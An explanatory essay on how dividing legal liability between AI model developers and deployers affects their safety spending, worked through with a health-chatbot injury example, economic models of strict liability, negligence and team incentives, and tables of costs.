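# How Dividing Liability Between AI Developers and Deployers Changes Spending on Safety

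## Who can make an AI product safer, and how liability reaches them

AI liability law determines who pays when a product built on artificial intelligence causes harm. Most such products come from at least two firms. A developer trains a general-purpose model, which can handle many kinds of task, and supplies it to others. A deployer builds that model into a product or service, or runs it for users. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly, for the user of a system.) When the product hurts someone, a court can make the developer, the deployer or both pay. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to spend money beforehand to make harm less likely. Economists call this spending "care", which for AI firms means safety investment in alignment training, testing, safeguards and monitoring.

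*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) traces the economic theory of accidents to the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner in the early 1970s. The theory's basic model has a single injurer who controls the risk, whereas two firms usually each control part of the risk from an AI product.

Suppose a large lab trains a language model and sells access to a company with twenty employees, which uses it to build a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. A user with weak kidneys asks how much of a common painkiller she can take for her back. The chatbot recommends a dose suitable for a healthy adult, she takes it for two weeks, and her kidneys fail. The lab had trained the model to answer medical questions fluently without first asking about other conditions. The company had never tested the chatbot on questions from kidney patients or had anyone with medical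 training check its answers. Either firm might have prevented the injury by acting differently.

### What each firm can do

| Only the developer | Only the deployer | Either firm |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and filter the training data | Limit who may use the product, and for what | Filter the model's answers |
| Shape the model's behaviour through alignment training | Test answers in the product's own field, such as questions from kidney patients | Attack the system on purpose to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) |
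| Test the model for dangerous capabilities before release | Have a person review answers before anyone acts on them | Watch traffic for signs of misuse |
| Change the model's architecture | Monitor what happens to users afterwards | Train the model further on a narrower set of data (fine-tuning) |

Most of the measures in the developer's column require access to the model's internals and a lot of money, while those in the deployer's column require knowledge of the users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for firms that build on its models, recommends human review of outputs wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields. It also suggests that these firms make users log in, limit the length of what users can type, and write instructions that keep the model on topic. The lab in the kidney case could do little of this, because it does not run the chatbot and may not know that kidney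 patients use it.

Developers and deployers can both filter and monitor how a product is used. OpenAI offers its customers a free tool that flags unsafe text, and tells them that they may prefer to build their own. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company also sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly score high, and cuts off its access if they continue, usually after seven days. If the deployer attaches an identifier to each user, OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation.

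The table's columns are less fixed than they look. A deployer that has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can retrain the model and run many of the lab's tests on the result. One that reaches the model over the internet can do far less. Deployers can also undo the lab's safety training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers did this cheaply while keeping most of the model's abilities. In one experiment it cites, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safety training by accident. The health company could do this without noticing, for example by fine-tuning the model on transcripts of friendly nurses.

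Williams and colleagues point out that a firm which modifies a model may know little about how the lab made it, while the lab cannot foresee every modification. Foreseeing them gets harder as more organisations build on a lab's models. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts work that shapes the model itself with older safety engineering, which assesses risk in the context of use. A dose that is safe in one context can be dangerous in another, so good results from testing the model itself are weak evidence that it will be safe in a particular use.

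Sometimes one firm is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains its models and runs ChatGPT. In July 2026 a Florida man sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, as reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. The parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medicine also sued, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Because OpenAI fills both roles, the courts will not have to divide any liability in these cases between a lab and a separate health company.

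### How a firm decides what to spend

The single firm is also the right place to start with the economics. Let *x* be what the firm spends on safety, *p(x)* the chance of an injury given that spending, and *H* the size of the harm in money. Shavell takes the social goal to be the lowest total of safety costs and expected harm:

choose *x* to minimise *x + p(x)H*

Each additional dollar spent on safety lowers *p(x)*, but by less than the one before. The best level of spending, *x\**, is where one more dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Beyond that level, additional safety costs more than the harm it prevents.

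Suppose the kidney injury causes $1 million in harm, and the chance of it in a given year is 10% divided by (1 + *x*), with *x* in thousands of dollars. The table shows a few points on that curve, with all amounts in thousands of dollars a year.

| Safety spending | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Total cost | Firm's own cost if it pays a quarter of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 25 |
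| 4 | 2% | 20 | 24 | **9** |
| 9 | 1% | 10 | **19** | 11.5 |
| 19 | 0.5% | 5 | 24 | 20.25 |

A firm that pays for all the harm spends $9,000, because the ninth thousand saves about $1,100 of expected harm and a tenth would save only about $900. The last column shows a firm that pays for a quarter of the harm, perhaps because most victims never sue. It weighs costs in the same way but stops at $4,000, because further spending would mostly prevent harm it doesn't pay for. The chance of injury is then twice as high. With no liability, the firm would spend nothing.

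Customers can supply some of the missing pressure. Shavell shows that if buyers could see how risky each firm's product was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and firms would choose the best level of care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk across the market, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and without liability no firm would take any. Users of health chatbots are surely closer to the second situation, since nobody publishes injury rates by product. People who are harmed by an AI system but never dealt with the firm have even less leverage, because they cannot take their business elsewhere. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives this as one of three reasons for preferring liability to other policy tools.

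### Strict liability, negligence and product liability

Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its costs are *x + p(x)H*, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it chooses *x\**. Under negligence a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court sets that standard at $9,000, a firm that spends $9,000 owes nothing. Stopping at $4,000 would save the firm $5,000 but add $20,000 of expected damages, so complying is cheaper. In this simple model both rules lead to the same spending.

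Strict liability, however, requires a court to determine what caused the harm and how large it was. Negligence also requires it to determine how much care was worth taking and how much the firm took. Under negligence, a court cannot hold a firm to a precaution the court cannot observe, so the firm gains nothing in court by paying for it. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, treats it as a main advantage of strict liability that it should encourage every kind of care, including the kinds courts cannot observe.

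For AI the gap could be wide, because much of a lab's safety work consists of judgments about data and training that outsiders cannot easily reconstruct. Weil expects courts to ask whether a lab used well-established alignment techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. He compares this to road accident cases, where a judge asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth making. Uncertainty can also increase spending. Shavell finds that firms tend to take more care than is worthwhile when they cannot tell how much a court will require. A lab facing a vague negligence rule may therefore spend too much on tests that look good in court and too little on precautions that courts will not see.

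Product liability law makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Lawyers usually call this liability strict because the victim need not prove that the producer was careless. But the victim must still prove the defect, and if a court decides that question by asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed, the test comes close to negligence. New European rules of this type cover software in products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

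### Taking more care and doing less

Besides setting its safety spending, the firm chooses how much of the risky activity to undertake, including how many users to serve, which patients to accept, and whether to launch at all. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why the two rules affect this choice differently. Even at the best level of care, some risk remains, $10,000 a year in the example. The firm pays for that remaining risk under strict liability, but under negligence the victims bear it if the firm was careful.

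Suppose the company is considering opening its chatbot to a second group of patients, with the same costs and risks as the first. The expansion would earn $15,000 a year before safety costs. Under negligence, the company spends $9,000 on care, keeps $6,000 and goes ahead. But care and injuries together cost $19,000, so the expansion causes a net loss of $4,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the injuries too, so it would decline. The same reasoning applies to a lab deciding whether to sell a model for medical use.

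Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, use this distinction to assign different rules to different firms. They favour strict liability for developers, limited to risks that the state of the art makes predictable, because developers hold information that outsiders cannot get and so need a reason to reduce risk in ways a court cannot check. For the firms and people who operate AI systems, they prefer negligence in most cases and strict liability only where the use is exceptionally dangerous. For other uses, they argue, strict liability would add little safety and might discourage useful services.

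That last worry depends on an assumption outside Shavell's model, in which strict liability stops only activities whose costs exceed their benefits. It stops good ones when, for instance, a service helps people whom the firm cannot charge. Free or cheap health advice might well be such a service, so the objection has some force here. Users also affect the risk, since they choose how much to rely on a chatbot and what to tell it. Shavell reports that when both sides' activity affects the risk, no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both to make every decision correctly.

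### The cheapest avoider

Under the traditional negligence test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed a simpler test that puts the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. The court only has to identify the party in the best position to make the cost comparison and act on it, and leaves the decision to that party.

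In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, Wentworth (2023) applies the idea to AI and concludes that the manufacturer is best placed to prevent harm. He argues that some of a very large number of users will always be careless, so only a change in design can prevent the resulting harm. A commenter objected that deliberate misuse is different, because the cheapest way to prevent it is for the user not to do it. Wentworth's argument is persuasive when the choice is between a firm and its careless customers, but it helps much less in choosing between two firms. Li and colleagues likewise call the developer the cheapest avoider of design risks "especially when compared to the victim", which leaves open how the developer compares with the deployer.

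Shavell points out that the search for a single cheapest avoider assumes either party can prevent the accident entirely, alone, by taking one fixed precaution. If so, only the party with the cheaper precaution should act. In the kidney case neither firm can prevent the accident entirely. Suppose better alignment training would cost the lab $15,000 a year and cut the chance of injury from 10% to 4%, while a part-time pharmacist would cost the company $10,000 and cut it from 10% to 5%. With both in place it falls to 2%. The total cost of precautions and expected harm is $55,000 with the training alone, $60,000 with the pharmacist alone, and $45,000 with both. The company's precaution is cheaper, but the lab's gives the lower total if only one of them acts. Because the total is lowest when both act, there is no single cheapest avoider.

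Industry guidance has the same difficulty. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a voluntary profile from 2025, assigns a task to any firm whose information or capability is enough to act constructively on it, or is "substantially greater than others in the value chain". When two firms meet the first condition for the same task, the profile makes both responsible. This is sensible guidance, but it doesn't specify how a court should split a $1 million award between them.

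If the court holds the lab liable for all the harm, the lab pays for the training, but the company has no reason to hire the pharmacist, even though the pharmacist would now cost $10,000 and prevent $20,000 of expected harm. Perhaps the lab could require a pharmacist in its contract, if it knew enough about the chatbot to ask for one. If the court divides liability instead, both firms have some reason to act, but each pays for only part of the harm that its own precaution would prevent.

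## Dividing the damages between two firms that can both take care

In the kidney case, a court has one sum of damages with which to motivate two firms, and how it divides that sum affects how safe the result is. Suppose for now that both firms can afford any award, choose their safety spending at the same time, and make no agreement with each other about safety.

### A worked example

Let *x* be the developer's safety spending and *y* the deployer's, in thousands of dollars a year. Harm of 100 occurs with probability 1/((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)). Each firm's spending therefore removes a fraction of the risk that the other leaves, much as a second filter catches part of what slips through the first. If the deployer spends nothing, expected harm is 100/(1 + *x*), the same curve as in the single-firm example. The social goal is still the lowest total of spending and expected harm:

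choose *x* and *y* to minimise *x + y + 100/((1 + x)(1 + y))*

Each additional dollar from the developer lowers expected harm by 100/((1 + *x*)²(1 + *y*)) dollars. The developer should keep spending until that figure falls to 1, which happens when (1 + *x*)²(1 + *y*) = 100. The deployer's condition is the same with *x* and *y* swapped, so the two firms should spend equal amounts, and (1 + *x*)³ = 100. The cube root of 100 is 4.64, so each firm should spend 3.64. Expected harm is then 4.64, and the total cost is 11.9.

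If both firms are strictly liable and each pays half the damages, the developer minimises *x* + 50/((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)) and the deployer minimises *y* + 50/((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)). The 100 in the condition becomes 50, so (1 + *x*)³ = 50, and each firm spends 2.68. Expected harm rises to 7.37 and the total cost to 12.7.

If the developer pays all the damages, the deployer has no reason to spend anything on safety. With *y* at zero, the developer faces the same choice as in the single-firm example, so it spends 9 and the total cost is 19. Because the firms are alike in this example, putting all the liability on the deployer gives the same figures with the roles reversed.

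| Who pays the damages | Developer spends | Deployer spends | Chance of harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Best outcome) | 3.64 | 3.64 | 4.6% | **11.9** |
| Each firm pays half | 2.68 | 2.68 | 7.4% | 12.7 |
| Developer 75%, deployer 25% | 5.08 | 1.03 | 8.1% | 14.2 |
| Developer pays everything | 9 | 0 | 10% | 19 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |

A developer that pays all the damages spends 9 on safety, more than the 5.37 that the two firms spend together under an equal split, yet harm is more likely. The developer's last dollars reduce harm only slightly, and the deployer spends nothing, even though its first dollars would reduce harm a lot. With the developer spending 9, the deployer's first thousand would halve expected harm from 10 to 5.

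The equal split costs only about 7% more than the best outcome. When a firm's share of the damages is halved, it cuts its safety spending by less than half, because the risk grows as both firms cut back, making further cuts more expensive. But the chance of harm is still more than 50% higher than it should be.

Under the equal split, each firm bears a cost of 6.37, counting its own spending and its half of the expected damages. If both spent 3.64, each would bear only 5.96. Neither firm can bring this about alone, because a firm that expects the other to spend 3.64 can reduce its own cost to 5.56 by spending only 2.28.

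### Why no fixed split is enough

At the best outcome, the last dollar each firm spends on safety prevents exactly one dollar of harm. A firm that pays half the damages saves only 50 cents by spending that dollar, so it stops earlier, when its last dollar prevents two dollars of harm. The court has to charge a firm the full loss to make it spend the best amount, so getting both firms to do so means charging 200% of the loss in total. Shavell concludes more generally that when two injurers act independently, strict liability cannot lead both to take the best care if their combined payments equal the harm. The problem disappears if they act in concert, because together they bear the whole loss.

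Economists call this the problem of incentives in teams. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe who contributed what. If two partners split their income equally, each keeps half of what an extra hour of work earns, and so works too little. A developer and deployer who share liability are in the same position, except that they split a loss instead of income.

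*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out Holmstrom's proof that no pay formula can induce a team to produce the best possible output if the members divide exactly what they produce. This holds even for a formula that cuts everyone's pay sharply when output falls short of a target. Suppose a team of two is producing the best possible output, and one member slacks off a little, so that output falls by a dollar. He has saved about a dollar's worth of effort, so his pay has to fall by at least a dollar to deter him. But nobody knows which member slacked, so the other member's pay has to fall by a dollar too. Their combined pay would then have to fall by two dollars, although output fell by only one.

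The proof assumes that the members do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that if they do, a scheme that punishes all but one randomly chosen member after a bad result can sometimes produce the best effort without discarding any money. But a court could hardly choose at random whether a lab or a health company pays damages.

Courts usually know something about what each firm did, but setting the shares accordingly does not always help. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) analyses two firms that dump waste in the same landfill and pay for the damage in proportion to the waste each has dumped. Each additional barrel does more damage than the one before. A firm that dumps more pays a larger share, but it also increases the total damages, and part of that increase falls on the other firm, so both dump too much.

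Dividing damages by contribution does work when the two risks are separate. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, describes two hunters who fire independently, one of whose shots injures a bystander. If one fired twice and the other once, the first pays two-thirds of the damages. Each hunter then expects to pay the full harm multiplied by the chance that he caused an injury, just as he would if he had been alone. An AI product has separate risks if, for example, the model might leak personal data it memorised in training and the deployer's customer database might also leak. The kidney injury is different because it required both a bad answer from the model and the company's failure to catch it.

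Golding also shows that a court that can observe each firm's care can restore the right incentives by making the shares depend steeply enough on that care. In the worked example, the court could set the developer's share at (1 + *y*)²/((1 + *x*)² + (1 + *y*)²). If the firms spend equally, each pays half the damages. If the developer cuts its spending from 3.64 to 3, its share rises to 57%, and its total cost rises from 5.96 to 6.09. Neither firm gains by changing its spending, so the best outcome holds even though the payments add up to the loss. But the court must be able to measure safety spending accurately, and a court that can do that could also use a negligence rule.

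### A negligence standard for both firms

Suppose the court requires each firm to spend 3.64. A firm that complies owes nothing. If only one firm falls short, it pays the entire 100, and if both do, they share it.

A deployer that expects the developer to comply can spend 3.64 on care and owe nothing. If it spends slightly less, it becomes liable for the full loss, and its total cost jumps to about 8.28. Spending even less raises that cost further. The deployer therefore complies, and the developer does so for the same reason. The rule works because each firm would bear the full loss if it alone were careless. When both comply, neither pays damages, and the victims bear the remaining expected harm of 4.64.

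Golding proves that the two firms will not both choose to be careless and split the damages. Each firm would prefer this to complying only if its cost were below 3.64, so their combined cost would have to be below 7.28. But two careless firms together bear the whole social cost, which is at least 11.9. At least one of them must therefore pay more than 3.64 and would do better to comply. This holds however the court divides the damages between careless firms, so the division matters much less under negligence than under strict liability.

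Making a careless firm pay for everything when the other firm was careful can change whether it takes care. Kornhauser and Revesz compare joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole award from either liable firm, with a rule under which each firm owes only its own share. They assume that a careless firm pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. Under that assumption, a deployer in the worked example that owes half would be careless when the developer complies. Cutting its spending to 2.28 raises expected harm by 1.92, of which it pays 0.96. Its total cost is 3.24, less than the 3.64 it would cost to comply. If it owed the full 1.92, it would comply.

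### When the court gets the standard wrong

So far we have assumed the court knows that the right standard is 3.64. To calculate it, the court would need to know how much each firm's precautions cost and how every combination of them affects the risk. Shavell (2002) notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that a court usually cannot set the right standard for one party without working out the right care for the other. In the example, the deployer should spend 3.64 if the developer spends 3.64, but 9 if the developer can do nothing. To decide whether a health company tested its chatbot enough, a judge would first have to decide how good the lab's alignment training should have been.

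The table shows what happens when the court sets a wrong standard and the firms know in advance what it will be.

| Required of developer | Required of deployer | What the firms do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.64 | 3.64 | Both comply | **11.9** |
| 2 | 3.64 | Both comply | 12.8 |
| 7 | 3.64 | Both comply | 13.3 |
| 7 | 7 | Both fall short and spend 2.68 | 12.7 |

A lenient standard for the developer gives a slightly worse result than splitting strict liability equally. The developer takes only as much care as the court requires, and the deployer has no reason to make up the difference. If the court requires too much of one firm, that firm overspends on safety. If it requires too much of both, each finds it cheaper to fall short of the standard and share the damages, so they take exactly as much care as they would under the equal split.

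Courts can also misjudge how much care a firm took. Golding identifies two opposite effects when the firms cannot predict the mistake. A firm may spend less on care, because the court might find the other firm careless too and split the damages between them. Or it may spend more, to lower the chance that the court finds it careless. If the mistakes are small, a court can set a standard of care that makes these effects cancel out, but it would need to know a lot about its own mistakes.

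The problem is harder when the firms know something that the court can never find out. In Golding's example, a car maker trades fuel efficiency against safety. The company knows how much it would cost to make a particular model safer, while a jury hears one side call it cheap and the other call it expensive. A single standard will then be too low for firms that could improve safety cheaply and too high for the rest. It generally helps to base each firm's share of the damages on how careless it was, because even a firm that cannot reasonably meet the standard then gains by coming closer to it. This advantage could matter for AI, because courts will probably know less about the cost of retraining a language model than about the cost of a stronger car door.

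If the court required the developer to spend 9 and the deployer to spend 3.64, the result would be surprisingly good. The developer would find compliance too expensive and accept paying for all the harm. It would then spend 3.64, the cheapest level for a firm that bears the full loss. The deployer would comply, and the total would be 11.9. By setting the developer's standard too high, the court would in effect make the developer strictly liable while keeping the negligence rule for the deployer.

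### Strict liability for one firm, with a defence

A legislature could adopt that combination openly. The developer would pay for all harm unless it proved that the deployer took too little care, in which case the deployer would pay. Shavell analyses the same structure for an injurer and a victim, as strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. The deployer spends 3.64 to avoid liability, and the developer also spends 3.64 because it then bears the full loss. Under this rule, unlike under negligence, one of the two firms always compensates the victim.

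The court now needs to observe only the deployer's care. This is a reason to place strict liability on the firm whose safety work is harder to observe. For most AI products, that firm is the lab. A court can find out fairly easily whether a health company employed a pharmacist or tested its chatbot on kidney patients.

The rule also works better than negligence when the court makes certain mistakes. If the court sets the deployer's standard at 2, the deployer spends 2, but the developer notices the greater risk and raises its own spending to 4.77. The total is 12.5, compared with 12.8 when the court makes the same mistake about one firm under negligence.

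But the court still has to know enough about both firms to set the deployer's standard. The deployer may also serve too many users and skip precautions that the court cannot see, which are the usual weaknesses of negligence.

Li and colleagues would extend strict liability from developers to "backend" operators, the firms whose continuing services keep an AI system working. A lab that runs its model on its own servers seems to fit this description. Li and colleagues also criticise the attempt in European policy documents to find the one operator with the most control. They think backend operators and "frontend" operators, which decide when and how to use a system, are not alternatives to each other. The worked example supports this view, because it is far more expensive for either firm to act alone than for both to act.

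### Making each firm pay the full loss

Another solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the harm. Holmstrom argues that a team needs an outsider to run a scheme that does not balance the budget. In Border's version, every member gets a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it misses, and nobody in the team keeps the money left over.

A liability rule could make the developer pay 100 to the victim and the deployer pay another 100 to the state. Each firm would then bear the full loss, so each would spend 3.64. The court wouldn't have to set a standard of care or observe either firm's precautions. Shavell proposes payments to the state for accidents involving autonomous vehicles in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*. He concludes that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks about the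 same as with no liability, while strict liability with damages paid to the state would reduce them.

Double payment can lead two firms to withdraw a product that is worth more than it costs. Together the firms spend 7.28 on safety and expect to pay 9.28 in damages, a total of 16.6, although the product's true cost in care and harm is only 11.9. A health chatbot worth 14 to its users would be worth having, but the firms could not cover their costs and would withdraw it. The state could return the surplus as a fixed subsidy, paid whether or not accidents happen, though it would have to estimate the right amount. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a milder rule, due to Miceli and Segerson, in which each firm pays for the additional harm it causes. Payments under that rule also add up to more than the victim's loss.

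Double payment also gives the firms reasons to cooperate in harmful ways. An accident that reaches court costs them 200 together, so they could offer the victim 120 to keep quiet and still save 80. And if they plan their safety spending together, they will treat each accident as a loss of 200 and spend 4.85 each, which raises the total cost to 12.6. Ordinary shared liability, by contrast, gives the best result when the firms coordinate. This is a real objection to double payment because labs and their customers always have a contract with each other.

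### Precautions that replace or require each other

In the worked example, each firm's spending makes the other's somewhat less useful, but both are still worth having. Other products can lie at either extreme. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts from "weakest link" systems, where it depends on the smallest effort.

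Suppose the lab and the health company can each run a filter that catches the same dangerous answers, so that a dollar spent by either has the same effect. The chance of harm is 1/(1 + *x* + *y*). The best total spending is then 9, and it doesn't matter which firm spends it. If one firm pays all the damages, it spends the full 9. If they split the damages equally, each wants total spending of only 6.07 and would rather the other firm provide it. This is the case where it makes sense to look for a single cheapest avoider, because if one firm's filter were cheaper, the court should put all the liability on that firm.

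At the other extreme, each firm's effort is useless without the other's. For example, a lab may need reports from deployers to find a fault, and then rely on them to install the corrected model. Suppose the chance of harm is 1/(1 + m), where m is the smaller of the two firms' spending on safety. If one firm must pay all the damages, the other spends nothing on safety. The liable firm's spending would then achieve nothing, so it spends nothing either, and harm is certain.

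| Total cost | Worked example | Either firm's effort will do | Each effort useless alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 11.9 | 19 | 26.3 |
| Each firm pays half | 12.7 | 20.2 | 26.3 to 100 |
| One firm pays everything | 19 | 19 | 100 |

In the last column, an equal split can produce the best outcome, with each firm spending 6.07. A firm that cuts its spending by a dollar also wastes a dollar of the other's, so it weighs half of what the two could save together against half of the additional harm. The earlier proofs do not rule this out, because they assume that a firm can always improve the result a little by acting alone. But both firms can also end up spending nothing, since neither has a reason to start if it expects the other to do nothing, and the total cost then stays at 100. A negligence standard of 6.07 for each would solve this. If neither firm spent anything, at least one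 would owe 50 or more in damages, so it would rather comply, and the other would then comply too.

The same forces apply when a court changes only one firm's share. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), a study of pay in teams, finds that when one member gets a stronger reason to work, colleagues whose work complements his also work harder, while those whose work could replace his are tempted to do less. The study concerns employees, but giving a lab a larger share of the damages could similarly lead its deployers to take more care or less, depending on whether their precautions complement the lab's or could replace them.

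### Joint liability for AI systems that keep changing

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposed an allocation of liability while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The allocation depends on whether a firm deploys the system once or keeps updating it, and on whether the problem in the data comes from outside or from people acting strategically, for example by trying to trick the system.

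| Source of the data problem | Deployed once | Continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes, or data is missing | Developer | Developer |
| People manipulate the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads licence plates at a parking garage. The developer should have to update the software if a country changes the design of its plates, while the garage should bear the loss if drivers use fake plates. But attackers can feed biased material to a chatbot that learns from its users, so both the firm that trained the model and the firm that offers it to users should have to guard against the attack.

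Their main reason is that the firm that deals with the user may lack the knowledge or the technical means to correct a bad answer, while the developer cannot retrain the model after every complaint. Quick fixes may require the two to work together, and shared liability would encourage that. For continuously deployed AI, they propose a joint duty to correct unlawful results promptly, which the developer could not pass on to deployers or users by contract.

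The model largely supports them on this point. If a correction needs both firms, making only one of them liable can leave the fault uncorrected, whereas sharing liability can lead both to act. A duty to correct promptly also works like a negligence standard, so it could get the firms to act when each would otherwise wait for the other. In the main example, sharing also results in a total cost of 12.7 instead of 19.

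The reasoning, however, supports dividing damages in more cases than their table does. Suppose doctors revise the safe dose of a painkiller and the chatbot keeps recommending the old one. By Kretschmer and colleagues' test, this is a change in the outside world, so the developer alone should pay. But the health company may be the first to hear of the new dose and could easily check its product's answers. If it never pays, it has no financial reason to check. In the model, the division of damages depends on whether both firms can reduce the harm at reasonable cost, and the source of the data problem is at best a rough guide to that.

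"Joint liability" also leaves open how the firms finally divide the damages. In the worked example, once the developer's share rises above about 90%, the deployer spends nothing on safety, and the result is hardly better than if only the developer were liable. Even an equal split leaves both firms spending less than they should. Under joint liability, which Kretschmer and colleagues expect to provide "strong incentives", each firm has a weaker incentive than if it bore the whole loss, but the product is safer because both firms are working on it.

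They would exempt developers from liability if developers disclose enough about their inputs, such as training data. This resembles a negligence rule with disclosure as the only required precaution. Liability would then give a lab good reason to publish its documentation, but no further reason to improve the model. If the documentation did not lower the risk, the deployer would pay for everything, and the total cost would return to 19. The exemption makes sense only if disclosure helps deployers prevent a large part of the harm.

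For open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, Kretschmer and colleagues would place liability first on the deployer. They point out that volunteers have often fixed open-source browsers and operating systems quickly without the threat of liability. If volunteers provide safety work worth 3.64, a deployer that bears the full loss will add 3.64 of its own, which is the best possible outcome. If they provide none, the deployer spends 9 and the total cost is 19. The case for exempting open-source developers therefore depends on how much safety work they would do without liability.

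## When the developer moves first and the deployer finishes the work

The worked example has so far assumed that the two firms choose their safety spending at the same time. In practice, a lab usually finishes a model before a deployer starts building on it. The deployer can then test how safe the model is and decide what to add. A lab that expects this can spend less on safety and leave more of the work to the deployer.

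Suppose, as before, that both firms are strictly liable and each pays half the damages, but the developer now chooses *x* first. The deployer then minimises *y* + 50/((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)), so it sets 1 + *y* = √(50/(1 + *x*)). When the developer spends less, the deployer spends more, but not enough to make up the difference. Knowing this, the developer cuts its spending from 2.68 to 1.32, and the deployer raises its own from 2.68 to 3.64. The chance of harm rises from 7.4% to 9.3%, and the total cost from 12.7 to 14.2.

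Now suppose a regulator also requires the finished product to have at most a 10% chance of causing harm, and makes only the deployer responsible for meeting this limit. The firms already do better than 10%, so the rule looks harmless. But the developer now knows that the deployer will have to close any gap. If the developer spends nothing, the deployer must spend 9. The developer's only cost is then its half of the damages, 5, which is less than the 5.96 it bore before. So it spends nothing, the chance of harm rises from 9.3% to 10%, and the total cost rises to 19. (This assumes that the product earns enough to keep the deployer in business.)

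Economists who study AI supply chains say a safety requirement on one firm backfires when it leads the other to cut back so far that the final product is less safe. Weak requirements on deployers reduce safety in the model from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) but change nothing in the one from Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). Both models are mainly about minimum safety requirements that a regulator sets in advance, not damages that a court awards after an accident, so their results apply to liability only where a legal standard works like such a minimum.

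### A weak floor that backfires

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains the idea with a restaurant analogy. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

In the simplest version of the model, a developer adds an amount of safety *g*, and then a deployer adds *d*. The product's final safety is *g* + *d*, and customers pay more for a safer product. The firms share the revenue, and each pays for its own safety work:

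developer's profit = *δr*(*g* + *d*) − *c*₀*g*²

deployer's profit = (1 − *δ*)*r*(*g* + *d*) − *c*₁*d*²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work. Because costs rise with the square of the amount, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms. The developer then invests, and the deployer decides whether to invest or give up. If either firm gives up, both earn nothing.

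Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the deployer adds 0.25 however much the developer has done, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

A rule could require the deployer to bring the product to at least 0.4. If the developer then adds nothing, the deployer has to add the full 0.4, and the developer collects half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost. That is more than 0.1875, so the developer adds nothing. Without the rule, adding nothing would have earned the developer only 0.125, because the deployer would have added only 0.25.

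If the developer adds no safety, it earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. The deployer can supply all the safety without making a loss if the floor is at most 0.5. So when the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, the developer adds nothing and final safety equals the floor.

| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
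|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.5** | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.5** | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | **1** | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.4 reduces safety by a fifth and costs the deployer almost 80% of its profit. A floor above 0.5 raises the safety of any product that meets it, but the developer still does as little safety work as it can without driving the deployer out of business. If the floor is above 2, no division of the work is profitable for both firms, so there is no product.

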